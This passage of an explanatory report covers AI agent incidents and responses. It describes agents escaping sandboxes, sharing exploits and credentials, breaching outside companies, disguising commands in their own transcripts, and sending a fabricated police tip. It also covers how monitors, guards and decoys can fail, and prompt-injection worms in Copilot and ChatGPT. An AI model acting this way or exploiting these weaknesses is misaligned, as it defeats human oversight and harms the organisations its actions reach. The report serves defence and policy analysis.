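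With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or one test of a team, to predict how safe a team will be.

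Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each leave a problem to someone else. The manager split the software into eight parts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick people. When they did, they were less likely to fix it.

Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank by 84%, to about 4 points, after the researchers accounted for three behaviours: whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

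That percentage is less certain than the gap. A model labelled the behaviours after reading how each run had turned out. This may have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The team tried several remedies on the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Average gain over the ordinary team |
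|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |

The group chat let agents report problems but made no agent responsible for solving them. The safety lead had to ensure the whole program met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

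Using a safety lead alone worked unevenly across models, and combining it with a written specification was the most dependable approach. However, the teams contained no hostile agents. If an attacker compromised the safety lead, the lead's power to change every file would make the damage worse.

### A simple model of spread

Whether a failure dies out depends on the quantity that Nagaraj and Lee call η, which a short formula splits into three parts. If each compromised agent contacts k others, each contact succeeds with probability p, and guards intercept a share c of the contacts, then:

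further agents compromised by each one = k × p × (1 − c)

If each compromised agent contacts 10 others (k = 10) and each contact has a 30% chance of compromising the recipient (p = 0.3), each compromised agent compromises three more on average when nothing intervenes. If guards intercept a fraction c of contacts, that average falls to 3 × (1 − c). The spread dies out only if the average is below one, so the guards have to intercept more than two thirds of contacts.

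| Share intercepted (c) | Further agents compromised by each one | Expected total after five rounds, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 364 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 21 |
| 67% | 1 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The totals assume that the attack does not run out of new agents. Reducing contacts also helps. If the company halves k to 5, its guards need to intercept only a little over a third of the contacts.

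**Slow interception.** Suppose the compromised agent contacts one other agent an hour for ten hours, and staff can stop it only by disconnecting it. If they disconnect it after three hours, it compromises 0.9 other agents on average and the spread dies out. After four hours, the average is 1.2 and the spread grows. If the agent sends all ten messages in the first minute, disconnecting it an hour later prevents none of them. Documents it has written can also continue the spread by reaching new readers after it is disconnected.

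Cleaning infected agents one at a time may achieve little, because cleaned agents catch the infection again. *AgentWorm* (2026) models agents that each contact five others per round. It assumes that 40% of contacts spread the infection, the rate for the most resistant model it tested. If each infected agent has a 5% chance of being cleaned per round, about 95% of agents are infected in the long run. By the same formula, staff would have to clean more than two thirds of infected agents every round to end the outbreak.

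**Shared blind spots.** Suppose a company uses two guards that each intercept 60% of bad contacts. If their misses are unrelated, together they intercept 84%, and each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.48 others. If both miss the same contacts, together they intercept only 60%, and each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.2 others, so the failure keeps spreading. To stop the spread, the second guard would have to catch more than a sixth of what the first one misses.

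ORBIT's monitor and guardian appear to share a blind spot of this kind. They run on the same small model with the same blocking criteria, and neither reduced collusion. The two were not tested together, so the results don't show how many runs both would have missed. Combining the monitor with a test of the finished code would be better than combining it with the guardian.

### Evidence from real systems

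Laboratory estimates of p vary widely. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. Its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 0.05% of attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a success rate of about 3.8% for a set of stronger attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

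With no guards and a 3.8% success rate, a compromised agent would need at least 27 contacts to compromise more than one other agent on average. At the 69% measured for GPT-5.6 Luna in the file-sharing experiment, two contacts would be enough. The tests used different models and attacks, so neither figure is a general estimate. The spread model also assumes that a successful attack copies itself onward, which may not happen.

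None of these studies measured k, p or c among agents in everyday use. A company could estimate k from its own logs by counting how many other agents read each agent's messages and files. To estimate p and c, it could release a harmless self-copying marker in an isolated copy of its system and measure how far the marker spreads, first with the guards off and then with them on.

Researchers have shown that self-copying attacks work in real products. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft's Copilot halve the financial figures in a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the new document, which could then infect others. Måløy told Microsoft in March 2026. In July, he got around its second fix within a day. Joos's *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that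 hides inside Word docs* (2026) reports that he published his findings after 144 days without a working fix.

An earlier demonstration used email accounts connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed the flaw it exploited in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Neither report describes an outbreak among ordinary users. In the Word attack, each new step requires someone to use an infected document as source material, so k would depend on people's habits as well as on Copilot.

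*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested an AI-driven worm that broke into computers through software vulnerabilities and copied itself to an average of 20 machines in seven days. A guard that checks messages between agents would not stop this worm, because it can spread without persuading another agent.

The clearest real case of spread between agents is still OpenAI's message board. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* reports that agents used it to share credentials, exploits and assignments. The malicious OpenClaw add-ons were also real, but they reached users through a common registry and did not need to pass between agents.

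Agents have also left messages for one another on public websites. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, probably during internal testing. They used 3,700 names and shared test answers and ways around sandbox restrictions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a risk assessment that found 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. These counts show how many posts agents could have read, but to estimate p, investigators would also need to know which agents read them and what those agents did next.

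## Government guidance on agent incidents in the United States and allied countries

On 16 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. NIST wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from tests that summer and hacked real organisations or websites.

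*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence", or SI, in its title to mean AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the term in official communications. The term doesn't imply that the agents are smarter than people.

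### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight, and they can be implicit. An incident need not affect anyone outside the company. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

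Two versions of the invoice task show why prompt injection falls outside the first definition:

- An outsider hides text in an invoice telling the agent to pay into a different account, and the agent obeys. The attacker directed the payment, so this is not a control incident.
- Nobody plants anything. The agent has a limit of €5,000 and an invoice for €8,000. It finds a manager's password in a shared folder, logs in as the manager and approves the payment. This is a control incident, because the agent got around a control and nobody told it to.

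If the password had expired and the login had failed, the second case would be a near-miss.

The company probably loses more in the first case, since the money goes to a thief, but the definition sorts events by cause rather than damage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, had already proposed a similar division. It classed prompt injection as an attack on an AI system and malfunctions as a separate category of harm that the system causes.

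One event can still belong to both categories. When an agent breaks into another company's systems on its own initiative, the break-in is a control incident for the agent's developer and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for the victim.

Staff may not know the cause of an incident when an alert arrives. They might see a payment to an unfamiliar account but not find the hidden text that caused it until the next day, so the first response has to be the same whatever the cause. How the company classifies the incident matters later, when it decides which reports to file and what to fix.

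### Ten practices in five stages

The agencies build on NIST's existing advice for cybersecurity incidents and add steps for agents that act on their own.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Give each agent only the access it needs, and run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, the harness, the computer it runs on and the network |
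| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep records of refused tool calls as well as completed ones, and revoke any credentials the agent has used |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restart | Rebuild systems from copies known to be clean |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell organisations whose systems the agent passed through, even if they were not its final target |

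They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A developer that ignored them might therefore have to explain why in court after an accident. The lawyers also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

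The agencies also want independent auditors to assess developers' controls. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't hire established incident-response firms. Those firms know more about break-ins but probably less about interpreting a model's reasoning, so a developer may need both kinds of auditor.

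### Limits, decoys and tested monitors

Operators should define each agent's intended security boundary and permitted actions. This makes interception simpler because the harness can compare an action with a list instead of judging the agent's intentions. For example, if an invoice agent may contact only the mail server, the purchasing system and the bank, the harness can block a connection to any other address without determining the reason for it.

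A list of permitted addresses does not help when an agent misuses one of them, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out through a package store they were supposed to use. Two other recommendations address that route more directly. The first is to limit communication between agents to intended channels and look for places where agents could leave notes, copies of a model or anything else for later. The second is to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

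The agencies recommend planting decoys, known as canaries, to reveal agents that have gone outside their limits. A canary might be a fake password that hardly anyone would have a legitimate reason to access. Ordinary safeguards can raise a hundred false alarms for each real one, but staff can act on a canary alert with little investigation.

Decoys catch only agents that come across them. Suppose a password store has 200 entries, five of them fake. An agent that opens 20 at random has a 41% chance of opening at least one fake. With 20 fakes among the 200, the chance rises to 89%. An agent that copies the whole store will always trigger the alarm, but by then it also has the real passwords.

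Decoys may also work against hostile agents. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deception because attackers' agents currently favour speed over stealth. A more careful agent might learn to recognise the decoys, so operators would need to change them.

Practice 4 advises developers to test monitors by having both people and AI systems attack them, and to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs. Developers should also treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Anthropic hides its agent's commentary from auto mode's reviewer for the same reason.

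Johnson adds that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers now do almost exactly this, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. For investigations, the agencies advise that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check the analysis, which is more practical than having people read everything. METR's inquiry into the July intrusion would not have met this standard, since most of its analysis came from a model that had taken part in the attack.

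### Shutdown and restart

Operators have to decide in advance whether agents keep working if their monitor fails. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

A monitor that works 99.9% of the time would be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An agent making one tool call every five seconds would make about 520 unmonitored calls in that time. Stopping the agent during outages prevents this but interrupts its work. If each outage lasts five minutes, there would be eight or nine interruptions a month, which seems acceptable for an agent that can hack but excessive for one that sorts documents in an isolated folder.

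The agencies want software to automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents once staff find a problem. If only the agent that triggered the alert were paused, other agents could still use whatever it had shared.

Practice 7 covers the decision to start again. Developers should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown tools and permission limits all work. They should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Senior leaders then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

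Passing a replay of a past incident can make a system seem safer than it is. In July, OpenAI's rebuilt package store would probably have passed a replay of the first takeover, but agents soon escaped through new flaws. Leaders would have had to ask the harder question of what else the agents could reach if they found another flaw.

Recovery during training can also teach an agent to evade monitoring. For example, if a developer penalises an agent whenever a monitor catches it writing to a forbidden folder, the agent may learn to leave the folder alone, or it may learn to write somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. The agencies therefore advise developers to choose a recovery method that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

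### Approval, reversal and faster containment

On 1 May, Australia, the United States and three allies issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance for organisations that use agents. It covers five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, connections between systems, and actions that investigators can't trace to anyone responsible (NSA, 2026). It recommends introducing agents gradually and reassessing them as threats change.

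CISA issued a third piece of guidance, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), on 30 November. It concerns criminals and states that use agents to break into networks. CISA had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

The three differ most in when a person makes the decision:

| Guidance | Written for | When a person decides | How it limits damage |
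|---|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance, May | Organisations that use agents | Before each high-impact action | Restricted access and the ability to reverse actions |
| Key practices, October | Developers training or testing agents | Before a run starts or restarts | Automatic shutdown and rebuilt systems |
| CISA alert, November | Organisations that attackers' agents may target | Before any attack, by approving containment steps | Designated staff carry out those steps at once |

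Asking a person to approve each high-impact action suits a company whose agent pays 30 invoices a day. It would help little in a test with thousands of agents, each trying to hack an assigned target. People decide whether such a test is safe enough to run, and software has to enforce the limits. Damage from the test can also be harder to undo, because a company may be able to recall a payment, but a developer cannot make another company's stolen passwords secret again.

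CISA advises having designated staff carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", which shortens the time needed to decide on a response. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, another security company, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

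If detection takes 30 seconds, the decision an hour and the shutdown a minute, the response takes 61.5 minutes, far too long to stop those attackers. If a designated engineer can revoke the credentials after three minutes of checking, the response takes 4.5 minutes. That is fast enough to stop the average attacker but not the fastest ones, so some steps would have to be automatic.

Preapproval also makes it easier to shut down something important by mistake. A hospital might let the engineer on duty disable one account or disconnect one computer, but require a second person's approval before taking patient records offline. The smaller steps are easy to undo and might be enough if staff take them early.

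However, disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent, because it can act through many connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop raised this concern and wanted containment to be based on the agent's permissions instead. For the invoice agent, this means cancelling its access to email, purchasing and the bank together, wherever the software is running.

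### Who must be told, and when

Practices 8 to 10 ask developers to tell affected organisations, the government and the public. Developers should meet their legal duties first and then voluntarily share further details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA reports that public disclosure should come "as early as feasible" where appropriate. State and EU laws set firmer deadlines:

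| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
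| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national regulators | Up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 after a death, and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, with the postponed high-risk rules below |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

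The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

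A US Senate bill would add a rule requiring the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

Each of these fixed deadlines starts when the developer discovers or confirms the incident, so none limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the security executive Ariel Parnes gives three delays from cases that developers have disclosed:

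- Anthropic did not detect for 72 days that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there. Parnes lists Services Australia's Medicare portal among the victims.
- Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.

The Philadelphia case shows that a shorter reporting deadline can achieve little by itself. Anthropic would have discovered the tip on about 28 September. A 15-day deadline would then have ended on day 87 and a 72-hour deadline on day 75, so most of the wait would have come before the discovery. California may not require a report of a false tip at all, because the critical safety incidents in its law mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk.

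The Australian figure is counted from the breach, so it doesn't show how long OpenAI waited after learning of it, which is what a legal deadline would measure. By OpenAI's own chronology, it alerted Hugging Face nine days after the break-in, on the day it found the stolen credentials. That would have met even a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery.

Victims who are notified late can also lose evidence. Parnes notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim told after 84 days would then have six days to save the relevant records, and one told after four months would have lost the earliest records about a month before. Keeping logs for 180 days would have given victims at least two months to save them in all three cases.

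### Whom the October practices serve

Parnes argues that the October practices mainly help the laboratories and leave out the organisations their agents reach. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

Parnes identifies two gaps. The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models, both serious risks for a company that uses agents. The agencies' list of things to monitor also omits identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act in other people's systems. Parnes considers identity logs especially valuable because the receiving system writes them, not the agent. METR's finding that some of OpenAI's agents disguised the commands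 in their own transcripts supports his view.

His own ten steps are for companies that use agents or might become victims. He advises them to give each agent a separate, short-lived credential, learn what its normal activity looks like, and keep audit logs where the agent can't change them. After an incident, he advises revoking the agent's permissions as well as stopping the program, since a stolen token may keep working, and searching for anything the agent left behind, such as new apps or published packages.

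Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, so he has a commercial interest in persuading such organisations that they need more protection. He also says the true number of incidents is over 80, but this is his own tally. The case for keeping independent logs doesn't depend on either figure, and a company could follow much of his list with tools it already has.

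The main reply is that the agencies state a narrower purpose, since the title of their document limits the practices to training and evaluation, and that NIST's broader guidance already treats prompt injection as a cybersecurity problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update that broader guidance for attacks on AI systems and possibly add a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

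The October text advises developers to create a channel through which affected outside organisations can report incidents, notify those whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. Such a transcript could have helped Hugging Face in July, when its staff had to reconstruct the attack themselves.

The reply explains the omissions but does not protect anyone while NIST writes the rest. Practice 8 helps a victim only after the developer has noticed what its agent did, which took 72 days in the Philadelphia case. Until the developer notices, outsiders have to rely on their own logs and alerts. Parnes also advises companies to write notification terms into their contracts with agent vendors and to make sure a laboratory can find the right person to contact. A police department that only receives an agent's message has no such contract,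 so it would need at least a published address that someone reads.
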